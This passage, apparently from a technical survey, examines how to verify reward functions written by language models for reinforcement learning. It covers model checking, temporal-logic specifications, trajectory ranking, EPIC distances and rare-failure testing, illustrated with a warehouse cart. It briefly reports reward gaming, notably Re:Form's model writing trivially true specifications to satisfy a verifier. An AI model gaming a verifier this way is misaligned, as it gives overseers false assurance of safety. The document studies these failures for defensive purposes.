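  // 0 = loaded, 1 = delivered, 2 = delivered after hitting someone
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [short] s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [long]  s=0 -> 1.0:(s'=1);
  [end]   s>0 -> 1.0:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "contact" = s=2;
```

The engineer then adds the rewards, which are 9 for a short trip, 8.4 for a long one and −5 for a contact. A model checker such as Storm works out which action has the highest expected reward in each state. The short route is optimal because its expected reward is 8.75, as before, compared with 8.4 for the long route. The model checker then calculates a 5% probability of contact under that policy, so the penalty of 5 fails before anyone has trained a policy. With a penalty of 20, the long route is optimal and the probability of contact is zero.

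For a larger model, the checker can find the probability of contact by repeated averaging. It first assigns 1 to every state where contact has happened and 0 to all others. Then it repeatedly replaces the value of each state without contact with the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If each of the ten steps in the aisle carries a 0.5% risk, the value at the entrance settles at 1 − 0.995¹⁰, about 4.9%. A simulator would estimate this probability from a sample of trips, and it would need many millions of trips for an accident that happens once in a million.

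The engineer states the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for limits on the probability of events. This formula allows a contact on at most 1% of trips, with ◇ meaning "at some point":

P≤0.01(◇ contact)

A cart that never leaves its parking space meets this requirement. To rule that out, the engineer can demand that the cart reach the bay without touching anyone on at least 99% of trips:

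P≥0.99(¬contact U at_bay)

The checker can also compute the lowest probability of contact that any policy achieves. For the cart it is zero, so a safe policy exists and the reward is at fault. If the lowest probability were 3%, no reward could produce a policy that meets the 1% limit, and someone would have to change the warehouse.

Whoever builds the model has to supply the 5%, and the proof is only as reliable as that figure. Engineers can enter a range instead. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a 2026 tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues, covers models whose probabilities are known only to lie within an interval. If the risk in the aisle is between 1% and 10%, the penalty has to exceed 60, the threshold for a 1% risk, to keep the cart out over the whole range.

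### Checking the policy that training produced

To find the best behaviour, a model checker has to consider every action in every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects in the model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), however, uses a model of intensive care small enough for the model checker Storm to check in full.

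Maintaining several bridges is harder. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models three bridges that share a budget over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 0 to 9, and the agent chooses one of four actions for it every year. Three bridges have 1,000 combinations of ratings and ten would have 10 billion, before counting the budget and the year.

The tool COOL-MC avoids most of these states by checking only a finished policy. It starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action there, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state. The resulting model has no choices left, and Storm computes the probability of a safety violation in it.

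For the three bridges, the trained policy had a violation probability of 3.5%, while the lowest possible was 0%. Gross made up the rates at which the bridges deteriorate, so these numbers do not apply to real bridges. He takes the difference as a sign that the learned policy is suboptimal, but either the training or the reward could be at fault. An engineer could find out which by computing the violation probability of the policy that earns the most reward. If that were also 3.5%, better training would not help.

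An engineer cannot work out how to fix a policy from a probability alone. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) had a language model suggest repairs. They trained a simulated cleaning robot with a reward function that gave points for cleaning, changing rooms and charging at the right moment. Running out of energy ended the episode but carried no penalty. The policy's average reward of 67.8 did not reveal that the robot had a 60% probability of running out of energy, which the researchers computed with the model checker Storm.

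Gross and Spieker then extracted every state in which the policy's action led directly to a violation. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each state and action and asked what had gone wrong. The model explained the mistake and proposed another action. They forced the policy to take the proposed action in that state and ran Storm again. They compared the results with those of a simple rule that always takes the policy's second choice.

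| Unsafe event | Original policy | GPT-4 Turbo, given a description in words | GPT-4 Turbo, given PRISM code | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Standing idle wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The language model did better than the simple rule only on energy, which was also the only problem still serious afterwards. In one case its advice doubled the risk, which the researchers knew only because they ran Storm a second time. They reviewed 44 explanations and judged about three quarters of them correct. The method changes only the last action before a violation, and by then the robot's battery may be too low for any action to help. Changing the reward and training again would at least give the robot an incentive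 to charge earlier.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used no reward function. A language model wrote the weights of a small neural network directly, and the model checker Storm checked the policy and returned the computed probability as feedback. In all 18 runs on three small environments, the first network reached the highest possible probability of success. In a harder test, the policy had to keep a reserve of fuel, and the method produced a policy that did so in all six runs.

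A high task score is a poor substitute for a proof, because a policy that chooses correctly in nearly every state can still be unsafe if the few remaining states are dangerous. In one of the six runs, the language model edited the network to agree more often with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met the fuel requirement. It met the requirement again after one round of feedback from Storm.

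### The nearest existing systems

There appears to be no published system that proves safety properties of free-form reward code written by a language model. Some related systems test the trained policy, verify a different kind of program or derive the reward from a verifier.

Reward Copilot has a component that checks specifications by testing trained policies, without proving anything about the code. Tandon, Mishra and colleagues describe the system in *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* and built it for problems such as tuning a database. The user lists requirements for the finished system. A language model writes ten reward functions per round, and the program trains a policy on each and measures how it behaves. An evaluation scores 1 if the policy violates no requirement and 0 otherwise, and reward functions that average above 0.70 go on to a ranking.

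Tandon and colleagues call the result an informal feasibility certificate. A policy could pass while violating a requirement in 29% of evaluations. A cart that hits someone on 5% of trips would score about 0.95 and pass easily. Still, Reward Copilot's policies met the requirements significantly more often than Eureka's, because Eureka has no step that checks for violations.

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) proves properties of generated code, but the code controls a robot directly instead of defining a reward. An algorithm converts each program into an automaton and combines it with every possible sequence of sensor readings. A model checker then proves that the program obeys a set of rules, or returns a sequence of events in which it breaks one. Yang and colleagues trained the language model further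 on the programs that passed, and report a 30 percent improvement in its chance of writing a compliant program.

They also prove that verified programs remain safe when a robot runs them one after another, without a separate check of the combination, as long as the transitions between programs meet a condition. Suppose a forklift must lower its forks before driving. A program that ends by raising the forks obeys this rule, and so does one that begins by driving, but running them in that order breaks it.

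Proving properties of a control program is more useful than proving properties of a reward function. A rule like "never drive towards a person" applies directly to the control program, whereas a reward function affects the robot only through training.

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) turn the relationship round and use a verifier to produce the reward. They train language models to write plans for robots, such as the order in which to stack blocks. People write the safety rules in a formal planning language, for instance that no block may ever stand on a fragile one. An existing program called VAL checks each plan and puts it into one of five categories, from the lowest reward to the highest:

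1. The plan is unreadable.
2. It breaks a safety rule.
3. It contains an action that is impossible at that point.
4. It is safe but misses the goal.
5. It is safe and reaches the goal.

Fan and colleagues call this scheme a reward machine, although it sorts finished plans instead of tracking the stages of a task. The categories' reward ranges do not overlap, so a plan that breaks a safety rule always earns less than one that only misses the goal. Within the second and third categories, the reward rises with the number of steps before the first error, divided by the length of a known solution. Dividing by the length of the model's own plan would let the model raise its reward by writing shorter plans.

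Under this order, a refusal to write a plan counts as an unreadable answer, and an unsafe plan scores at least as high. When the model cannot find a safe plan, the reward therefore does not encourage it to refuse, and may encourage it to write a dangerous plan.

After ordinary training on examples, Qwen3-14B broke safety rules in 0% to 10% of its plans, depending on the type of task. Training with the verifier's reward reduced this to 0% on three types and 2% on the fourth. Each figure comes from 50 test problems, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. One of the 200 plans broke a rule when the problems were worded formally, and eight did when the same problems were worded in ordinary language.

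### Who writes the specification

People supply the rules in all of these systems. A language model could also translate the rules from ordinary sentences into temporal logic, and several recent papers measure how well models do this. The results vary widely. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), only 8.3% of GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning, or 14.7% when the prompt included five examples. As in the "magma" example, the main fault was that well-formed formulas used names that did not match the system or did not exist in it. In *LTLGuard* (2026), which tested small models, Mistral-7B translated 7.1% of requirements correctly by itself and 40.0% with added examples and symbolic checks.

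These are old or small models, and both papers promote systems meant to improve on them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models translated most of its requirements perfectly or almost perfectly within a few attempts. The models easily handled requirements of the form "when this happens, do that", but had much more trouble with those that involved permission, exclusion or different roles, even short ones. Warehouse safety rules are often of the harder kind, such as "only a supervisor may open the aisle to carts". Success within a few attempts is also less useful than success on the first, because someone still has to pick out the correct translation.

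Small words can cause the trouble. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that models identified the basic facts well but often combined them wrongly. In one case, a model treated "unless" as a simple negation when it meant "until". Suppose the rule for the cart is "after an alarm, stand still unless a supervisor resets you". With G for "always" and W for "until, or forever if that never happens", the two readings are:

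- intended: G(alarm → (still W reset))
- misread: G((alarm ∧ ¬reset) → still)

Under the second formula, the cart must stand still only while the alarm is sounding. Once the alarm stops, the cart may drive off even if nobody has reset it. A model checker could correctly prove that a policy meets this formula.

A specification can also be so weak that almost anything satisfies it. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a language model to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Training rewarded specifications that the verifier could prove, and the model exploited this by writing trivially true ones. To counter this, *Re:Form* added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a known correct one, which somebody has to supply.

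A wrong name has a similar effect for the cart. If the event is labelled `contact` in the model of the warehouse, but a language model writes a requirement about `collision`, a new label that no state has, the probability of `collision` is zero and every policy passes. Engineers can catch this by using the checker to compute the highest probability of `collision` under any policy. If that is also zero, the requirement is empty. Training may reduce the problem, since *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that models trained on a solver's feedback write fewer such empty conditions.

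This gives some support to an objection to verifying rewards at all. The reward function is already a specification of what the designer wants, so a reversed sign in it is a specification error. Someone who writes plus instead of minus in the reward can make the same mistake in the property, and the solver will then prove that the incorrect reward satisfies it.

The objection is right that a proof only compares two statements, but the comparison is still useful if they come from different sources. If only one has the sign wrong, the solver reports a conflict and someone investigates. As with reward critics, this advantage mostly disappears if the same model writes both statements after misreading the same instruction. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) similarly criticizes translation by a single model because nothing outside the model checks for its blind spots.

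As with separate safety costs, it seems best for people to write the requirement and for the language model to write the reward. A warehouse manager may not know whether a contact penalty of 5 is too small, but can say how many contacts per 10,000 trips are acceptable. If a language model has to put the rule into logic, the manager can still test the translation on examples. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) proposes generating test cases to check solver code written by language models, and the same idea works here. One recorded trip could show a cart that waits after an alarm until a supervisor resets it, and another could show a cart that drives off as soon as the alarm stops. The misread formula accepts both trips, and the manager would see that the second should fail.

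## Testing a reward in simulation

Engineers can use recorded trips to test a reward function, just as they can to test a translated rule. They run the reward code over each recording, add up the rewards and check that better trips get higher totals. This takes seconds, far less time than training a policy on the reward, but only training shows what an agent will do to earn that reward.

### Ranking recorded trips

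Suppose the engineer has recordings of three cart trips. The first takes the long route, the second goes through the aisle without contact, and the third goes through the aisle and hits someone. If the contact term has the wrong sign, the trip with the collision returns 9 + 5 = 14, more than either of the others, so comparing it with either one exposes the error. With the sign corrected and a penalty of 5, the three trips return 8.4, 9 and 4. The reward passes the check because the collision now ranks last, but training on it would still send the cart into the aisle.

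The test misses this fault because it compares single trips, whereas training compares averages over many trips. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines how a reward ranks both single trajectories (recorded runs) and probability distributions over them. In its driving example, the reward ranks a safe drive first, then a mixture of safe drives and crashes, then a car that stays idle, and a certain crash last. The equivalent test for the cart compares 20 long trips with 20 short trips, where one of the short trips ends in contact. The long trips average 8.4 and the short ones 8.75, but a warehouse manager would choose the long trips, so the reward fails the test.

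The proportion of collisions in the set has to be realistic. If the engineer included a collision in one of every five short trips, the short trips would average only 8.0, and the faulty reward would pass.

Knox and colleagues include this kind of comparison among their eight checks for reward functions. If people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the reward function should give it a higher score. Their survey of 19 driving papers can also help engineers choose which recordings to collect. In 13 of the papers, the reward function rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as outcomes such as arriving without a crash. One penalised lane changes, which lowers the score of a car that moves over to give a pedestrian more room. An engineer could find this problem by comparing the scores for a recording of that manoeuvre and one of a car that stays in its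 lane and passes close to the pedestrian.

### How CARD decides whether to train

CARD, the system in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, uses a ranking test to avoid wasted training runs. In their position paper *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu describe CARD as a language model acting as a judge, but according to the CARD paper itself, no model judges anything in this test. Ordinary code calculates returns and compares them. The procedure, called trajectory preference evaluation, goes like this:

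1. GPT-4 writes a reward function, and the system trains a policy on it. The runs of that policy go into a store, each marked as a success or a failure at the task.
2. GPT-4 revises the reward. The system applies the new code to the stored runs and calculates each run's return per step.
3. If the successful runs score higher than the failed ones, the system trains a policy on the new reward and adds its runs to the store.
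4. If they do not, the system skips training. It tells GPT-4 how often the successful runs came out ahead and shows it the details of two runs.

In its strict form, the condition in step 3 is

min G(τ⁺)/|τ⁺| > max G(τ⁻)/|τ⁻|

where τ⁺ is any successful run, τ⁻ any failed one, G the return and |τ| the number of steps. Even the worst success has to beat the best failure. In practice the system accepts a reward if the share of correct comparisons exceeds a threshold, which was 0.8 in the experiments.

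CARD's test divides a run's total reward by its length because an episode usually ends when the task is done, so a failed run lasts longer and can collect more reward simply by going on. But training maximises the total, so it can favour behaviour that the test scores lower. For example, the cart earned 0.5 for every metre towards the bay and lost nothing for rolling back. A delivery earned 14 in ten seconds, or 1.4 per second, while shuttling back and forth earned 0.15 per second, so this reward would pass CARD's test. Over a two-minute episode, however, shuttling earns 18, so training would favour it over delivery.

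The labels cause a second problem because they record only whether the robot completed the task. A cart that hits someone and then delivers its box counts as a success, and one that stays parked counts as a failure. With a contact penalty of 20, the collision trip returns −11, or −1.1 per second, while the parked cart loses only 0.1 per second. The strict condition would therefore reject this safe reward and accept the penalty of 5, under which the collision trip earns 0.4 per second. The looser threshold would accept both if collisions were rare among the successes. An engineer can fix the labels by marking every trip with a contact as a failure, but the penalty of 5 would still pass because a clean long trip earns 0.525 per second, more than the collision trip's 0.4.

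On 10 of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, CARD trained policies that matched or beat those trained with expert rewards. It used about 14,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per task, compared with about 660,000 for Eureka. Removing the preference feedback clearly lowered performance on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. On one of these, unlocking a door, GPT-4's first revision made no difference. After feedback that successful runs should score higher than failed ones, GPT-4 added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply. On two tasks, a third round of revision lowered performance considerably. The performance figures are all success rates, so they don't show whether the test ever kept a dangerous reward out of training.

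### The distance between two rewards

Sometimes the engineer already has a reward function to compare with, such as an expert's. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this purpose called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Computing it doesn't require training a policy, and it ignores two differences that never change the best policy: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and adding shaping in the form that Ng, Harada and Russell described.

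EPIC first removes the shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action and E is the average over them. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for arriving in s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) from the reward for leaving it. The term γR(s′, A, S′) averages over ways of leaving s′, so it contributes −γΦ(s′), and the two cancel. The other terms remove Φ(s) and a leftover constant in the same way.

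The method then draws a sample of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 if the two rewards are equivalent on the sample and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The cart's reward has a contact penalty of 5, and the reference reward has a penalty of 20. Because the cart's reward depends only on the state in which a move ends, the first stage adds only a constant, which does not affect the correlation. If 10% of the sampled moves end at the bay and another 10% end in a contact, ρ is 0.84 and the distance is 0.29. If only 0.5% end in a contact, roughly the rate on the short route, the distance falls to 0.16. If none do, the distance is 0, and the comparison cannot distinguish the dangerous reward from the safe one.

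How large a distance is too large? Gleave and colleagues prove that if a policy is the best one under reward B, its loss under reward A, compared with A's own best policy, is at most

16K‖R_A‖ D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ measures the typical size of the rewards, and K grows with the mismatch between the sampled moves and those the best policies make. The bound guarantees that the loss approaches 0 as the distance does, but at ordinary distances it can be very loose. For the cart, with a discount factor of 0.95, a distance of 0.29 and K at its lowest possible value of 1, the bound is about 650, which is more than the cart could lose by hitting someone every second forever.

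A small distance does not guarantee the same route, either. Penalties of 11 and 13 are 0.04 apart in the sample with many contacts, but they lead to different routes because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 12. Using 11 when the right penalty is 13 causes only a small loss, because the two routes are then worth nearly the same.

EPIC can reveal a difference that a test of the finished policy would miss. In one example, an agent crosses a small grid with a cliff along one side. Two rewards, called Path and Cliff, produce the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends to. If it may slip, the best policy under Cliff is to accept a penalty of 1 to walk further from the edge, because the penalty for a fall is 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but someone who trained a policy on each in a simulator without slipping could conclude that they were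 equivalent. Similarly, a warehouse simulator in which people always step aside would not reveal that the cart's penalty is weak.

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the distance predicts how a trained policy performs. They compared several rewards with the true one in a maze where an agent had to reach a goal behind a wall. They then trained policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

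| Reward | Distance, sample from random moves | Distance, sample from random and expert moves | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from known reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons of runs | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
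| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the three learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward was associated with a good policy in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so Mirage had a smaller distance than any learned reward, but the policy trained on it did very badly in both mazes. Adding expert moves to the sample got the agent round the wall often enough to reveal the fault. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a black-box test of a reward can predict behaviour only on the moves it covers, and that the same is true of tests of trained policies.

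*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC's first stage for evaluating learned rewards on moves outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. This matters less for a reward written as code, which computes the same formula everywhere, though a shaping term may return an absurd value for a cart that jumps across the warehouse in one step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies comparisons in which the sample covers few of the possible moves.

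The main difficulty with generated rewards is that there is no reference reward to compare them with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several rewards and trusting a large cluster more, because several methods arrived at the same result. That argument is weak for 16 programs written by one language model. If the model tends to write programs that omit people in the aisle, those programs will form the largest cluster.

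### Training a policy and counting violations

Once a policy exists, the engineer can count harm directly. A student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning did this for rewards written by GPT-4o, on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one the arm picks up an object and places it at a target, and in the other it slides an object to a target. The students compared GPT-4o's first draft with a reward refined in a Eureka-style loop, and then tried three further measures:

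- A KL penalty, which lowers the score of a policy the more its choices differ from those of a reference policy. The reference here was trained only on whether the task succeeded.
- An ensemble of three generated rewards, in which each step pays the lowest of the three.
- Physics penalties for large commands, sudden changes and events such as dropping the object.

They counted the steps at which the arm's command was too large and those at which it changed too abruptly ("jerk violations"). The correlation column shows how closely an episode's total reward tracked success at the task.

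| Task and method | Success | Correlation of reward and success | Commands too large | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding: first draft | 14% | 0.28 | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Sliding: refined | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Sliding: KL penalty | 58% | 0.87 | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Sliding: ensemble | 52% | 0.79 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| Sliding: physics penalties | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Pick and place: first draft | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
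| Pick and place: refined | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Pick and place: KL penalty | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |
| Pick and place: ensemble | 4% | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Pick and place: physics penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |

On the sliding task, GPT-4o's first draft of the reward subtracted the distance to the target and a small penalty for effort but gave no bonus for finishing, so a near miss scored almost as well as a success. Refinement fixed this and raised the success rate from 14% to 64%, but the arm also moved more jerkily. On pick and place, the KL penalty produced the highest success rate but more than doubled the jerk violations, so a search that ranked these policies by success would have kept the jerkiest one.

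The correlation is also a poor guide to safety. It reached 0.99 for a policy that succeeded 3% of the time and issued oversized commands at 59% of steps. An engineer who checked only jerk would have rated that policy among the gentlest. It had almost no jerk violations, which suggests that it held a large command nearly constant.

The students tested each policy on 100 episodes but did not report how many training runs they did, so we can't tell how much the figures would change with another random start. Oversized and abrupt commands are only indirect signs of danger, since the students did not measure force or damage. The report is marked 2025 but cites a preprint from July of that year, so it may date from 2026.

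### When an early ranking misleads

Comparing candidate rewards after a short training run saves much of the compute needed to train on each one to the end. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies when such comparisons can be trusted. Two training runs on the same reward can differ through luck alone, so RHYVE starts every candidate from one shared checkpoint. It makes copies, called forks, of the partly trained policy and everything else the training algorithm has stored. It then trains one fork briefly on each reward and scores all the forks with the same measure of task success.

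They repeated the comparison with three hand-designed rewards, at several points in training a robot arm to open a cabinet drawer. Some of the results appear below, with the rewards labelled A, B and C.

| Training steps before the fork | Length of the fork | Most frequent winner | Share of repeats it won | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | A | 75% | 0.0002 |
| 500 | 400 | A | 50% | 0.016 |
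| 1,000 | 200 | B | 100% | 0.092 |
| 1,500 | 100 | C | 100% | 0.056 |
| 1,500 | 400 | B | 100% | 0.094 |
| 2,000 | 200 | B | 50% | 0.003 |

At 500 steps, A usually won, but by a tiny margin. A weak policy rarely moves the drawer, so it seldom reaches the states where the rewards differ, and the ranking is mostly noise. Later forks separated the rewards more clearly, but the winner could still depend on the length of the fork. Five of the 16 combinations that Wu and colleagues tried on this task met their standard for a reliable comparison. The shares are all multiples of a quarter, so each probably comes from only a few repeats.

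RHYVE uses these results to decide whether to train on one reward throughout or switch partway. On the drawer task, the best schedule began with an easier reward and then changed to one closer to the real goal. Its peak success averaged 0.389 over eight runs, compared with 0.215 for training on the final reward from the start. The runs varied so much that this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.305). When Wu and colleagues gave direct training the extra computation that the forks had used, it reached a peak of 0.339, but its success fell to 0.019 by the end of training, compared with 0.163 for the switching schedule.

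Accident counts have the same weakness as measures of performance. A barely trained cart that never reaches the aisle will hit nobody there, whatever the contact penalty, so its clean record doesn't show how the cart will behave after another thousand steps. An engineer could use contacts instead of success in RHYVE's comparison, but only once the cart can deliver boxes. If the schedule switches rewards, the final policy is the one to test, because testing each reward separately leaves out the effect of the switch.

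### Varying the physics

A policy that behaves well in one simulator may fail on a real machine if the floor is more slippery or the motors are weaker. Domain randomisation prepares the policy for such differences by varying the simulator's physics during training. DrEureka uses GPT-4 to choose these variations and write the reward.

The prompt states the safety requirements before the language model writes the reward. For a four-legged robot that has to run at 2 metres per second, the prompt also asks for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. The winning reward multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If a joint exceeds its limit, the joint-limit term is 0, so the whole reward for that step is 0, however fast the robot runs. If the terms were added instead, enough speed could make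 up for the violation.

The reward program that a search selects may not follow every instruction in the prompt. For a robot hand that rotates a cube, the prompt asked for smooth, steady movement. The winning program has no term for sudden changes in the finger commands, and it defines but never uses a weight for an angular velocity penalty.

DrEureka then works out how far the physics can vary:

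1. It takes the policy trained on the winning reward and changes one property of the simulator, such as friction, while the rest keep their usual values.
2. It runs the policy, without further training, and records whether the policy still meets a success criterion.
3. It repeats this over many values and keeps the lowest and highest at which the policy succeeds. Ma and colleagues call the resulting ranges a reward-aware physics prior.
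4. GPT-4 receives the ranges and chooses which properties to vary and by how much. For friction, the test gave a range of 0 to 10, and one of GPT-4's answers narrowed it to between 0.5 and 5.
5. The system trains a new policy on each of 16 such answers.

Ma and colleagues ran the policies on a real robot on a five-metre track.

| Reward | Randomisation in training | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
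| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by people | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4 with the tested ranges | 1.66 (best policy 1.83) |
| DrEureka | Drawn at random from the tested ranges | 0.98 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4 without any ranges | 0.09 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4 with untested, very wide ranges | 0.08 |

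Without randomisation, the policy trained on plain Eureka's reward did not move forward, while the policy trained on the reward written with the safety instruction ran at 1.21 metres per second. This is good evidence that the instruction helped, although it compares only one winning reward of each kind.

The last two rows matter more for safety. With either choice of randomisation, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors. Ma and colleagues counted those runs as zero speed. The same reward had produced good policies in the other rows, so even a thorough check of its code could not have predicted the danger. An engineer has to test the reward together with the simulator settings used in training.

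Ma and colleagues couldn't identify the bad policies in simulation either. Each policy had trained under its own variations, which made the policies hard to compare there, so they tried all 16 on the robot. They list as a limitation that they had no method for choosing policies before deployment. In a later experiment, the robot had to balance on a yoga ball, and in the laboratory they strapped it to a central support in case it fell.

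The cart's engineer can also use randomisation to vary the floor, the load and the way people move, and should then report the results separately for each setting. If the cart hits someone on 1% of trips in nine settings and on 40% in the tenth, the average of 4.9% hides the unacceptable rate in the tenth.

### How many trips are enough

A test with no contacts may only have been too short. If the cart hits someone on a fraction p of trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of seeing no contact in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

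n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Contact rate | Trips needed for a 95% chance of seeing a contact |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If an accident happens with probability p on each trip, a test needs about 3/p trips to have a 95% chance of including at least one accident, so an accident ten times as rare takes ten times as many trips. If an accident happens in one in a hundred episodes on average, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 test episodes in the student project would include it.

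Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Suppose all 80 candidates in one Eureka search train carts that hit someone on 5% of trips, and the engineer accepts any cart that completes 59 trips without a contact. Each cart has a 4.8% chance of passing, so about four of the 80 would. The engineer should test the chosen cart again on new trips, without counting the results of the first test.

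Running more simulated trips reduces only the uncertainty about the contact rate in the simulator. If that rate is lower than the real one, a million trips will give a very precise estimate of the wrong rate. Model checking has the same weakness.

### Looking for rare failures

An engineer can find rare accidents sooner by letting a search algorithm control the test conditions, such as when people enter the aisle and how heavy the load is. At first, the smallest distance between the cart and a person is a better target than contact, because the algorithm can keep adjusting the conditions to bring them closer. If contact were the target, nearly every early attempt would score zero. *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* used a version of this idea when it trained the surrounding traffic to cause crashes.

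Such a search can produce accidents that no cart could avoid, for example by having a person jump under the wheels. The engineer can limit people to realistic speeds, or subtract points for improbable behaviour so that the search looks for the most likely accident. Even then, the search shows only that an accident can happen, and the manager also needs to know how often it would.

Importance sampling supplies the rate. It makes the dangerous condition common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf on one trip in 1,000, the cart hits them half the time, and no other contacts occur. The true rate is 0.05%, and an ordinary test would need 5,990 trips for a 95% chance of seeing a contact. The engineer instead has someone step out on half of the simulated trips. That is 500 times the real frequency, so each contact counts as 1/500 of one.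 In 200 trips the cart hits someone about 50 times, and the estimate is

50 × (1/500) / 200 = 0.0005

This is the true rate, found using a thirtieth of the trips. But the engineer had to know already that people stepping out were the danger. If the cart also skids on wet floors once in 1,000 trips, and the test doesn't change the floors, the skids are as hard to find as before.

Splitting needs less knowledge of the cause. The simulator saves its state whenever the cart comes within a metre of someone and restarts from there many times with different random events. It does the same at 30 centimetres. If one trip in ten reaches the first distance, one in ten of those continues to the second, and one in ten of those ends in contact, then the contact rate is

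1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

A hundred runs at each of the three stages would give about ten successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate. If the same 300 runs were ordinary trips, there would be only a 26% chance that any of them included a contact. Splitting works when accidents develop through near misses, but it saves few runs when an accident happens without warning, such as a box falling from a shelf.

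Every accident found this way can be added to the recordings for the ranking test, so that the next generated reward must score it below a safe trip before anyone trains on that reward. Knox and colleagues warn against adjusting the reward until the agent's behaviour looks right. They recommend using observed behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to tune shaping that the designer keeps separate from the true reward. If the cart hits a person who steps out from behind a shelf, a penalty for driving near shelves might let the cart pass the test, but it would leave the contact penalty at 5, and the cart would take the same risk wherever there is no shelf.

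## Human approval of reward changes

A test can show that a new reward sends the cart into the aisle, but a person still has to decide whether to use that reward. Su and colleagues list human approval among their remedies but do not say what the person would look at or what would happen if the person refused.

Approval differs from feedback. Someone who gives feedback helps the language model write a better reward, and the search then continues by its own rule. An approver can keep a reward out of training, or stop the policy trained with it from running on the machine, even if that reward is the best the search has found. Eureka, Text2Reward and a third system, REvolve, involve people only to give feedback.

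### What people did in three systems

In Eureka's experiment with human feedback, a person wrote the reward reflection that a script normally produces. The comments described how a simulated humanoid should change the way it ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people videos of this runner and of one trained on Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, although it was slightly slower, and Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. Human feedback can therefore improve a quality that the task score doesn't measure. But the viewers only compared finished runners, and their votes did not decide whether either would be used.

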